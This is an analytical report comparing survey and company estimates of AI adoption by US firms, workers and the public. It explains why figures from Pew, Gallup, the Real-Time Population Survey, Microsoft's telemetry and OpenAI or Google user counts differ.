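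The most recent national BTOS rate is 24.6 percent of firms, for September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The first reading under the new wording, for November 3 to 16, 2025, was 17.3 percent. The question stayed the same between those dates, so wording cannot explain the rise of about 7 points.

During the winter, Bonney and colleagues found that firms expected AI use to reach 22 percent within six months. By early May it had reached only 19.8 percent, with no significant increase since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees. It passed 22 percent by the autumn.

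The employment-weighted rate has probably risen more slowly. Willison's October figures are 40.7 percent for the largest firms, 33.5 percent for firms with 100 to 249 employees, and 27.9 percent for those with 50 to 99. Dror Poleg's dashboard of Census data shows that roughly one-fifth of the smallest firms used AI in August. If the rate for all firms with fewer than 50 employees is about 22 percent, weighting by Allen's employment shares gives an overall rate of about 34 percent. That is still 20 points below the SBU figure for language models alone almost a year earlier.

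## How many US workers use AI: Gallup, Pew and the Real-Time Population Survey

Surveys of workers disagree too, though less than surveys of firms. Between September and December 2025, four American surveys put the share of workers using AI at 21, 36, 41 and 46 percent.

Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, reports the lowest figure, and the polling company Gallup reports the highest. The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey run by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. Another group of economists, Hartley, Jolevski, Melo and Moore, found 36 percent.

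| Survey | Dates in 2025 | Share of workers (%) | Subject | Least use that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | September 2–8 | 21 | AI | "some" of one's work done with AI |
| Hartley and co-authors | December | 36 | generative AI | any use at work |
| RPS | November | 41 | generative AI | a yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" |
| Gallup | October 30–November 13 | 46 | AI | a few times a year |

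### What each survey asked

In *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025), Pew Research Center first told respondents that AI can collect data, make decisions and complete tasks in the workplace, and that both employers and workers can use it. Pew then asked how much they had heard or read about AI at work. The 12 percent of workers who had heard nothing were not asked about their own use. Everyone else answered "how much of your work is done with AI?" by choosing all, most, some, not much, none or not sure. Pew's 21 percent counts the workers who chose all, most or some. The question has no reference period and doesn't measure frequency, so a person who uses a chatbot for two minutes every morning could reasonably answer "not much".

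Gallup asks only about frequency of use. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces its question, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", which does not define AI and has seven answers from daily to never. Gallup counts people as users if they choose "a few times a year" or anything more frequent.

NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that the RPS defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and names ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Midjourney as examples. The main question is simply whether people use it for their job. Further questions cover the previous week, which makes the RPS the only one of these three surveys to measure use over a fixed period. Like the RPS, Hartley and his co-authors ask only about generative AI.

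### Who answered

Gallup and Pew recruit their standing panels by random sampling. Gallup's late-2025 wave covered 22,368 employed adults, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, and all of them answered online. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* reports that 21 percent of workers do so, based on 5,010 workers with one job or a main job. Pew also interviews some people by telephone, and it weights its sample to represent U.S. adults.

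The RPS instead recruits from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online, with invitations sent by the commercial survey company Qualtrics (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The researchers pay $5.50 per completed survey, of which the respondent receives 30 to 50 percent ($1.65 to $2.75). The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics targets invitations to reproduce the national mix of sex, age, race, education, marital status, income and region. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64, of whom roughly 3,500 have jobs.

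The researchers then apply raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample matches known totals for all of them. The Hartley survey also uses a commercial source, the market research firm Dynata. Economic Innovation Group calls its first wave of about 4,300 people a probabilistic draw, but they were drawn from a company's pool of respondents, so they are not a random sample of American workers.

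Sampling error is too small to explain the differences. It is below 1 point for Gallup and below 2 points for Pew and the RPS, before accounting for weighting. Weighting could matter more. Gallup's Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 66 percent of employees whose jobs could be done remotely use AI, compared with 32 percent of other employees. These rates average 46 percent only if about 41 percent of Gallup's weighted sample have jobs that could be done remotely. If the true share were 35 percent, the overall rate would be 44 percent.

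Gallup weights by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, but not by occupation. Weighting by education should correct part of any excess of office workers. The RPS does weight by occupation, which is an advantage because AI use ranges from 7.6 percent of receptionists to around 80 percent of chief executives, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

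A paid online panel might still attract people who like technology, whatever their occupation. Bick and his co-authors checked for this by comparing the RPS with government household surveys. It closely matches them on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which were targets when they chose the sample. This shows that respondents have ordinary working lives, but they could still have unusual attitudes to AI. In a more relevant check, the researchers found that ChatGPT use in the RPS is close to the rate in a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access.

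### Comparing use at the same frequency

The four headline figures use different adoption thresholds. When the thresholds match, Gallup and the RPS have similar rates of daily use, but their weekly rates are further apart than their totals.

| Frequency, fourth quarter of 2025 | Gallup (%) | RPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any use that counts | 46 | 40.7 |
| Weekly | 26 (a few times a week or more) | 35.2 (at least once last week) |
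| Daily | 12 | 12 |

The Hartley survey implies the same daily rate. Allen reports that 36 percent of workers in its December wave used generative AI and 33 percent of those users did so daily, which is about 12 percent of workers. The exact match is partly luck, because the RPS had already reached about 9 percent in November 2024, while Gallup's daily rate was only 8 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Still, three surveys with different wording and recruitment now produce similar estimates of daily use.

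For weekly use the order reverses, and the RPS estimate is 9 points above Gallup's. A person who opens a chatbot once a week counts in the RPS but would probably tell Gallup "a few times a month". The same is probably true of many people with irregular habits. Someone who uses AI four times a month at random moments has about a 60 percent chance of using it in any particular week.

Occasional users who happened to use AI last week could account for the entire gap. In Gallup's survey, 20 percent of workers use AI at least a few times a year but less than a few times a week. One possible split, which is an assumption but not an extreme one, is that three-quarters of them use it about four times a month and the rest about three times a year. In that case, a little over 9 percent of all workers would be occasional users who used AI last week. Adding them to Gallup's 26 percent gives about 35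 percent, the same as the RPS.

Under that assumption, nearly 11 percent of workers in Gallup's survey use AI but did not do so in the last week, compared with between 5 and 6 percent in the RPS. That difference matches the 5-point gap between the two totals. People who have tried AI three times in a year may well answer no to the RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", but Gallup's scale has an option for them. The scale also has options for less frequent use, which Gallup's total excludes. Since 49 percent of workers answered "never", as many as 5 percent use AI once a year or less, and counting them would raise the total from 46 to about 51 percent.

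### Pew's lower figure

Pew asks what share of their work people do with AI, so its answers don't correspond exactly to any frequency in the other surveys, but they can be compared at the lowest threshold. About 21 percent of all workers do at least some of their work with AI, and another 27 percent chose "not much". Pew's figure for AI use is therefore 21 percent without the "not much" group and 48 percent with it. The higher figure is 2 points above Gallup's late-2025 total.

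Some people may say "not much" when they mean almost never, but "none" was available and 38 percent chose it. The filter question could make the estimate too low, because Pew treats workers who had heard nothing about workplace AI as non-users. If a tenth of them used it anyway, the total would rise by about 1 point. If they are excluded from the calculation, 23 percent of the remaining workers, those Pew did ask, did at least some of their work with AI.

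The RPS helps explain why so many users might choose "not much". The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, when 45 percent of workers used it. That is about 14 percent of the average user's hours, or five to six hours in a 40-hour week. Heavy users raise the average, so a typical user probably uses it for fewer hours.

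Regular AI users are also a minority in almost every task. Bick and his co-authors show each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and ask which ones they perform and which of those they regularly use AI for. More than 40 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent have one above 50 percent. The same worker can therefore truthfully tell Gallup that they use AI and tell Pew that they do most of their work without it.

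Counting workers who answered "not much" as users narrows the range across the four surveys from 25 points (21 to 46 percent) to 12 points (36 to 48 percent). Different thresholds for counting someone as a user therefore explain about half the spread in the headline figures, and almost no spread remains among the three surveys that measure daily use.

The remaining difference is harder to explain. Pew and Gallup ask about AI in general and report rates of 48 and 46 percent. The RPS and the Hartley survey ask about generative AI and report 41 and 36 percent. The broader question should produce a higher rate, because a warehouse worker, for example, might count a machine that sorts parcels. However, Pew and Gallup also recruit their panels randomly, while the other two use commercial online panels. Four surveys are too few to separate the effect of the definition from that of recruitment. If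 commercial panels attract AI enthusiasts, as critics of such panels might expect, the effect of the definition must be large enough to outweigh that.

Age explains little of the gap between the surveys. The RPS leaves out people over 64, but if they were 7 percent of workers and used AI half as often as everyone else, including them would lower the RPS rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### How the thresholds get mixed up

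A summary of polling results by the Economic Innovation Group states that the share of workers using AI rose from 16 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025 in Pew's data, and that Gallup found "the same percent" rising from 12 to 19. Pew's figures count workers who do at least some of their work with AI, whereas Gallup's 19 percent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, is the share of employees who used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2025. Kemp also reports that 40 percent used it at least a few times a year in that quarter and 8 percent used it daily.

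Gallup's August survey put total AI use among US workers at 45 percent and frequent use ("a few times a week") at 23 percent. Pew's rate for "some" use, from early September, was only 2 points from Gallup's frequent-use rate, and the two can be roughly compared as measures of regular use. Calling them the same percentage is misleading because it suggests that both pollsters put AI use at about 20 percent. A reader who then looks up Gallup's total will think that use doubled within months.

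Gallup makes a similar slip about its own data. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks its workplace results, states that 49 percent of US organizations have begun integrating AI but only 32 percent of employees use it regularly, and calls this a lag between integration and adoption. The 49 percent is the share of employees who say their organization has integrated AI. Large employers count for far more in that figure than they would in a share of organizations, and the Census Bureau's rate for firms was about half as high in the autumn of 2026. The lag also depends on counting only frequent users. By Gallup's broader definition, 53 percent of employees use AI, more than the 49 percent who say their employer has integrated it.

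Revisions also add to the disagreement. The RPS first published an estimate that 28 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2024. The current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, from Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows 33.3 percent for the same quarter. The interviews took place only once, so the increase of about 5 points must come from changes in weighting, data cleaning or classification. It is about three times the sampling error.

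Combining old and new versions of the RPS series will exaggerate growth. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites RPS papers for a rise from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026. In the current series, the rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, so about 5 points of the 17-point rise probably reflect the revision.

### Hidden and unnoticed use

All these surveys rely on people to report their own behavior, which some may conceal. The best direct evidence of concealment comes from students. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, note that surveys of AI use can disagree by up to 40 points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. This method, called indirect questioning, assumes that people describe others more frankly than themselves. If everyone answered honestly and knew their peers' habits, the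 two averages should be about the same.

Students reported AI use about 30 points higher for their peers than for themselves. Kale told KQED that students do not want to seem dishonest or unable to do the work. But the gap includes both how much students understate their own use and how much they overestimate everyone else's. If they overestimate by 10 points, concealment accounts for the other 20. The study is good evidence that large-scale concealment is possible, but 30 points is an upper estimate of it unless students underestimate their peers' use.

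The result may not apply to offices, because a student who uses a chatbot for an essay may be breaking a rule, while an employee may be doing what the boss asked. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that workplaces which encourage AI might see overreporting, and Imas agreed that context matters. Asking workers about their colleagues as well as themselves would show whether they overreport or underreport their own use in different workplaces. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this kind of misreporting, warns that some other techniques for getting honest answers confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

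Even moderate concealment would shift these estimates by several percentage points. If one in ten AI users denied using AI when Gallup asked, a reported rate of 46 percent would mean a true rate of about 51 percent. If one in ten non-users falsely claimed to use AI, the error would be about as large in the opposite direction.

Early workplace surveys cited by Allen found that a fair amount of AI use took place without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Employees may still report such use in an anonymous survey they trust. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" still explains much of the difference between worker and firm surveys, given how much AI use executives themselves now report.

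Other people use AI without realizing it. The Economic Innovation Group points out that specialized software may contain machine learning that its users never notice. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* adds that people may not think of spell checking and autocomplete as AI. This matters most for Gallup and Pew, whose questions cover AI in general. An insurance clerk whose software uses machine learning to flag suspicious claims is using AI, but will probably answer "never". The problem is smaller for the RPS because people usually know when they have typed a prompt, but it may be growing as office programs offer to draft replies unasked.

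Workers know even less about whether their employers use AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question on whether respondents' organizations had integrated AI. In the fourth quarter, 38 percent answered yes, 41 percent no and 21 percent did not know. Even if everyone who answered yes or no was right, the share of employees at adopting organizations could be anywhere from 38 to 59 percent. Excluding those who did not know gives 48 percent. Gallup warns that results from before and after the change can't be compared, since earlier respondents who were unsure had to guess or skip the question.

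In the same wave, 46 percent of employees used AI and 38 percent said their organization had integrated it, so at least 8 percent used AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it. By August 2026 that minimum had fallen to 4 percent. The true share could be much higher in both periods, because many employees at adopting organizations do not use AI.

### European workers and their employers

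Comparing workers' answers with firms' answers is another way to check for hidden use. The employment-weighted share of firms using AI should be at least as high as the share of workers who use it. If the worker share is higher, some firms must be failing to report use that their employees know about.

For years, US surveys of workers and firms disagreed widely about AI use. The St. Louis Fed notes that worker surveys found 35 to 40 percent of workers used AI on the job, while the main firm survey found that 5 to 7 percent of businesses had adopted it. It considers whether workers were using AI without their employers' knowledge, but attributes most of the gap to measurement. That explanation is persuasive up to a point, but the employment-weighted firm rate stayed below the Real-Time Population Survey's worker rate even after the Census Bureau broadened its question.

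The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey suits such comparisons better than an online panel. Its interviewers spoke face to face with about 36,600 randomly selected workers across 35 countries. Using this survey, Henseke finds that 12 percent of workers overall used generative AI for their job, with national rates from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. Henseke checks these reports against Eurostat's separate survey of firms.

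Eurostat's survey of firms covers more kinds of AI and omits the smallest firms, while the worker survey covers generative AI and includes the self-employed. A close match between their results would therefore not prove that either was accurate. A country with many automated factories could rank high for AI use by firms and low for use by workers. The comparison is more useful for ranking countries than for judging how much they use AI, because differences in the questions affect every country to some extent.

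European evidence also suggests that workers often start using AI on their own initiative. Henseke finds that education, analytical work and a say in workplace decisions strengthen the link between having a job suited to AI and using it, but workplace size does not. He notes that this fits German data linking employers with their employees, which show workers leading informal adoption. By contrast, the St. Louis Fed's researchers emphasize management practices and encouragement from employers. If Henseke is right, firm surveys will miss more use in countries where employees have more freedom to choose their tools.

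The European figure of 12 percent is far below the RPS estimate of 33 percent for American workers in August 2024, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the European interviews took place in the first half of the year, and people may be less willing to admit using a chatbot with an interviewer in the room. Henseke also cites an estimate that 3 in 10 European workers may have used AI-powered tools by 2025. Part of that increase comes from growth in use, and some of the rest probably comes from the broader term "AI-powered tools".

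### The US figures in 2026

The two longest-running quarterly series have continued to rise. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* give the first two Gallup readings for 2026.

| Quarter | Gallup, total (%) | Gallup, frequent (%) | Gallup, daily (%) | RPS, any use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 35.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 | 37.4 |
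| Q4 2025 | 46 | 26 | 12 | 40.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 50 | 28 | 13 | 43.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 52 | 30 | 15 | 45.2 |

In August 2026, Gallup's rates reached 53 percent for total use, 32 percent for frequent use and 16 percent for daily use. The gap between Gallup's total and the RPS has stayed between about 5 and 8 points. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, Gallup's total rose by 12 points and the RPS by 10. The gap between the weekly measures has also been stable. In the second quarter of 2026, the RPS found that 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, 9 points above Gallup's frequent-use rate, as in late 2025. A difference in wording would produce stable gaps like these. Because Gallup recruits its panel randomly and the RPS uses a commercial one, their agreement on growth is better evidence than either survey could provide alone, though both could share a bias if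 AI users are becoming more willing to report their use.

How fast AI use is growing depends on how often workers must use it to be counted. From the second quarter of 2025 to August 2026, total use in Gallup's surveys rose by about a third, while daily use doubled. Growth in the total, which is the more relevant measure of how many people have encountered AI at work, has slowed, with a rise of only 3 points since February. Daily use is a better guide to how much work involves AI, and it also rose 3 points over that period, but from a base of 13 percent.

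The Hartley survey no longer fits this pattern. In late 2024 it found that 30 percent of workers used generative AI, close to the RPS's 31 percent. A year later it was 5 points lower than the RPS, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's November 2026 update shows its adoption rate falling while the other two series rise. A real decline is unlikely because Gallup's much larger sample shows increases at every frequency of use. A change in who answers the Hartley survey is a more plausible cause, and comparing its respondents' occupations from wave to wave could test this.

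## How many people use chatbots: company user counts against polls of the public

The largest figures for AI use come from the companies that provide it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users". A month later, Google's parent company Alphabet announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Both are worldwide totals, so an American poll can't directly confirm or contradict them. Microsoft publishes estimates for individual countries, and its figure for the United States is about half what polls find.

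### What counts as an active user

An active user is an account or device that used a service at least once in a set period, usually a day, a week or a month. The company decides what counts as use, which may mean sending a prompt or only opening the app.

OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly users, which makes ChatGPT and Gemini look closer in size than they are. If half of Gemini's 1 billion monthly users opened it every week and the other half on only one day a month, about 7/30 of the second group would use it in any given week. Gemini would then have around 617 million weekly users. OpenAI would have nearly twice as many, although its published total is only a fifth larger than Google's. Traffic comparisons also suggest a wide gap. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app.

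The group being counted can change between announcements. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly active users of ChatGPT. In July, according to CTV News, the company wrote that "our models" reached more than one billion active users, and in September its figure was 1.2 billion "collective" users. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented the September figure as ChatGPT users and listed more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the wider wording added only those people, they would account for at most about 12 percent of the increase from 900 million to 1.2 billion, and most of the rest would be real growth in accounts.

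Google publishes separate user counts for separate products. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports over 1 billion for AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search. Many people use both, so the number using at least one could be from 1 billion to 1.95 billion. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) interpreted the app's count as excluding Gemini features in other Google products. The boundary is not always clear to users. Google has been replacing the voice assistant on Android phones with Gemini, so someone who has always asked their phone for the weather can become a Gemini user without deciding to try a chatbot.

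### From accounts to people

User counts can contain the account-matching errors that the TED-On framework describes. The economists Chatterji, Deming and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's logs with OpenAI in 2025, report that the company counts logged-in users by distinct login credentials and logged-out users by browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. A logged-out user who uses both a phone and a laptop in the same week, or who clears their cookies between visits, therefore counts twice.

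Shared logins lower the count instead. As an illustration, suppose 1 billion people use ChatGPT in a week. If 20 percent of them appear twice and 5 percent use only an account that someone else has already made active, the count will be

1,000 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.05) = 1,150 million

or 15 percent too high. Duplicates probably outnumber shared accounts now that most people own more than one device, but the rates in this example are guesses.

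A user count also omits people who reach the same AI through another company's product, such as a shop's customer service chatbot. Polls can miss built-in AI too, because many people don't recognize it. Brookings cites a late-2024 study by Gallup and Telescope in which about 99 percent of Americans used a product with AI features in a typical week, but only 36 percent realized that such products use AI. It also cites a Pew survey in which 57 percent of adults interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33 percent had ever used a chatbot. A defensible estimate of AI use could therefore fall anywhere from a third of the country to nearly all of it, depending on whether it included navigation apps and voice assistants.

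### How Microsoft estimates use in each country

Microsoft can observe activity on Windows computers whose users have not opted out of sending it diagnostic data. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how the company turns these records into national rates. Among Windows users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month, they first calculate the share who visit at least one of 19 AI sites or apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot. The 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, so a single visit to a chatbot is enough to count as use (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). AI features inside other software don't count.

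Misra and colleagues blend a country's rate of AI use with the world average when unusually few people there share their data. For a country with half the average rate of sharing, a raw AI use rate of 40 percent and a world average of 15 percent give an estimate of 27.5 percent. This makes estimates based on little data more stable, but it also pulls privacy-conscious countries toward the average, even if people there do use AI unusually often.

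The next step multiplies the result by an index of computer ownership. Because Microsoft sees little of what happens on phones, the researchers then scale up using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. They assume that people who use AI on a computer are no more or less likely than others to use it on a phone, and subtract the overlap:

total share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

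Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the US used AI in the first quarter of 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) and reports that 57.9 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work, outside work or both in the same quarter.

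| Period | Microsoft, ages 15–64 (%) | RPS, ages 18–64 (%) | RPS divided by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 26.3 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3 | 55.2 | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3 | 57.9 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 1.9 |

The RPS figures in the first two rows are averages of quarterly results. The last Microsoft figure comes from a news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It is less certain than the others because the report lists the same rate for the United Arab Emirates that Microsoft published for the previous quarter.

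### Why the US figures differ by a factor of two

Microsoft's rate covers the roughly 220 million people in the United States aged 15 to 64, and the RPS rate covers the roughly 207 million aged 18 to 64. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's rate implied 69 million AI users and the RPS rate about 120 million. The RPS leaves out some 13 million people aged 15 to 17. If none of them used AI, the RPS rate for Microsoft's age group would be 54 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 60 percent, so the difference in age ranges cannot explain the gap.

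Geography can't explain the gap either. By the same method, Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* finds average use of 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. Even if every RPS respondent lived in a metropolitan area, Microsoft's method would predict a rate of about 33 percent.

The time window is a more plausible explanation. The RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI?", names no period, so people who last opened a chatbot months ago may say yes. But about 86 percent of workers who used AI for their jobs in late 2025 had done so in the previous week, which leaves few lapsed users. A YouGov poll cited by Brookings found a larger group of occasional users, with 56 percent of American adults using AI tools in 2025 but only 28 percent using them weekly. That weekly rate is close to Microsoft's rate, but Microsoft's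 should be well above it because Microsoft counts anyone who visits at least once in its reporting period.

Estimating phone use from computer use is the weakest part of Microsoft's method. If mobile and desktop traffic in the United States were equal, for example, a total of 31.3 percent would imply that 17.1 percent of people use AI on a computer and 17.1 percent, partly the same people, on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their total too high. In this example, the total would be 17 percent with complete overlap and 34 percent with none, so no assumption about overlap brings it near the survey's estimate.

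A different ratio of phone to computer use could bring the total to 57.9 percent. If 17.1 percent of people use AI on a computer, 49 percent, or nearly three times as many, would have to use it on a phone. This is plausible, because chatbots have popular phone apps and people may use them where they have no computer. The researchers assume that AI use follows the same mobile-to-desktop ratio as general internet use, and acknowledge that this is difficult to validate. They also assume that owners of other computers behave like Windows users, although Macs are common among students and programmers.

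A comparison of world totals also suggests that Microsoft's estimates are too low. Microsoft estimated that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age population, or about 1 billion of 5.3 billion people, used at least one of the 19 tools in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where Misra and colleagues estimated more than 195 million AI users by mid-2025. That leaves about 800 million of Microsoft's 1 billion users in the rest of the world. Even if all 800 million used ChatGPT, at least a third of OpenAI's count would have to be duplicates, children under 15 or people over 64 for both companies to be right. The count certainly includes some duplicates, but these groups are unlikely to make up a third of it.

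Microsoft's series is more useful for tracking growth. Between the first and last rows of the table, its US rate rose by 25 percent and the RPS rate by 27 percent, even though Microsoft uses computer records and the RPS uses survey questions. A forecaster can reasonably use Microsoft's figures to see whether US AI use is speeding up, but multiplying them by population wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the number of users.

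### What other polls find

To check the RPS's commercial online panel, it can be compared with a survey by the research organization NORC, whose panel draws on random samples of households. Brookings commissioned questions in that survey in late June 2025, and 57 percent of the 1,163 adults surveyed said they used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The RPS rate for use outside work that quarter was 45.9 percent (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*). Reported use was higher in the randomly recruited panel even though it included people over 64, who use AI less.

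Nonresponse could still bias the results despite random recruitment. About 24 percent of the households that NORC approached joined its panel, and 82 percent of those are still active. Between 20 and 70 percent of panel members take part in a typical survey, so the overall response rate is between 4 and 14 percent. The question could also be read broadly. About three-quarters of personal users said they used generative AI for internet searches or browsing, and some of them may only have read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Microsoft's list of tools excludes those summaries.

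In a third survey from that spring, 63 percent of respondents used generative AI at least "rarely", compared with 51.9 percent in the RPS. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, questioned 1,503 people through a market research agency in May 2025. Like Gallup's workplace surveys, theirs offered a range of frequencies that included rare use, and some people who chose that option would probably have answered no to the RPS question.

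| US survey, spring 2025 | Any use (%) | Personal use (%) | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 51.9 | 45.9 | ages 18–64 |
| Brookings | not published | 57 | adults |
| Kelley and colleagues | 63 | 60 | adults |

Personal use is more common than use at work. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 17 percent of respondents used generative AI only for personal tasks and 3 percent only for work. In the RPS results for the second quarter of 2026, 61.8 percent of adults used it at all and 54.8 percent used it outside work, so only 7 percent used it exclusively for their jobs. A poll restricted to the workplace misses much of the public's use of AI, including use by people without jobs.

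Polls find higher usage when they ask about AI in general than when they ask about generative AI, and lower usage when they ask about a single product. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polls in which the share of Americans who say they never use AI tools fell from 26 percent in November 2025 to 17 percent in April 2026. At most 83 percent therefore used them in April, about 21 points more than the RPS rate for generative AI. Kelley and colleagues also cite a Pew survey in which about a third of US adults had ever used ChatGPT in early 2025, when 48 percent of the RPS sample used some form of generative AI.

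### How accurately people report their use

Comparing people's answers with records of their chatbot use would show how far these polls can be trusted. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and used software to analyze the same people's conversations. But they were studying how emotional attachment to the chatbot relates to the way people use it, so their results don't show whether users accurately report how often they use it.

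The best evidence on how accurately people report their use concerns older technology. In 2021, the communication researcher Douglas Parry and his colleagues combined earlier studies that compared self-reported use of phones, social media, games and the internet with logs. Across 106 results, the correlation between reported and logged use was only about 0.38, which means that differences in people's reports accounted for about 14 percent of the differences in their logged use. People both overreported and underreported their use.

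Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were about how much time people spent, which is harder to remember than whether they used something at all. The meta-analysis is therefore a weak reason to doubt that more than half of American adults use generative AI, but a better reason to doubt exact figures for how often they use it.

Wrong answers can make a poll's figure for daily AI use much too high even when its figure for total use is about right. Suppose 50 percent of adults use AI, and 10 percent of users and 10 percent of non-users give the wrong answer. The poll will report 45 + 5, or 50 percent, which is correct. If 12 percent use it daily and people make errors at the same rate, the poll will report 10.8 + 8.8, or nearly 20 percent. The overstatement is larger for less common behaviors because more people can wrongly claim them.

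### What people do with chatbots

Company logs are a better source than polls for what people ask chatbots to do, but the best-known studies of ChatGPT and Claude had very different results. The first Anthropic Economic Index, published in February 2025, analyzed about 1 million conversations with Claude. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, mostly software development, made up 37 percent. Arts and media tasks, mostly writing and editing, made up about 10 percent. In the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, computer programming accounted for only 4.2 percent of messages, while practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent.

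Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Anthropic matched conversations to a US government catalog of work tasks without knowing whether the user was at work. The ChatGPT study separated work from other uses and found that about 73 percent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. Even if every programming message (4.2 percent of all messages) had been for work, programming would have made up at most 4.2 / 27, or about 16 percent, of work messages, which is still less than half of Claude's share.

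The two studies also used different units: Anthropic counted conversations, while the ChatGPT study counted messages. Suppose coding conversations average ten messages and other conversations average five. Coding's 37 percent share of Claude conversations would then be 54 percent of messages, so using the same unit might widen the gap.

Both studies used language models to sort the text automatically, which protected users' privacy and made it possible to classify a million conversations, but their categories differed. A student's request for help with a Python exercise could fall under programming in one study and tutoring in the other. An engineer's request for an email about a software fault could count as programming or writing. Such cases can shift a few percentage points between categories, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 16 and 37 percent.

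Most of the remaining gap probably reflects who uses each product. Claude has long been popular with programmers, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, many of whom had never written code. Kelley and colleagues cite the ChatGPT study's estimate that these users were around 10 percent of the world's adults. Writing was the most common work use among ChatGPT users. Neither study measures what people use AI for in general, and combining their results would require knowing how many people use each product and how often.

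Both studies also left out business plans. The ChatGPT sample excluded users who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages, and programmers with confidential code have a good reason to refuse. Much coding has moved from chat windows to editors and agents that reach the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Anthropic's January 2026 edition found that computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app, but nearly half of traffic from API customers.

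User counts don't measure how much each person uses a product. The 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex are about 3 percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion. If each of them sent ten times as many requests as an average user of its other products, they would account for about 23 percent of all requests.

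## The Stack Overflow survey: how reported trust went from about 31 to 87 percent

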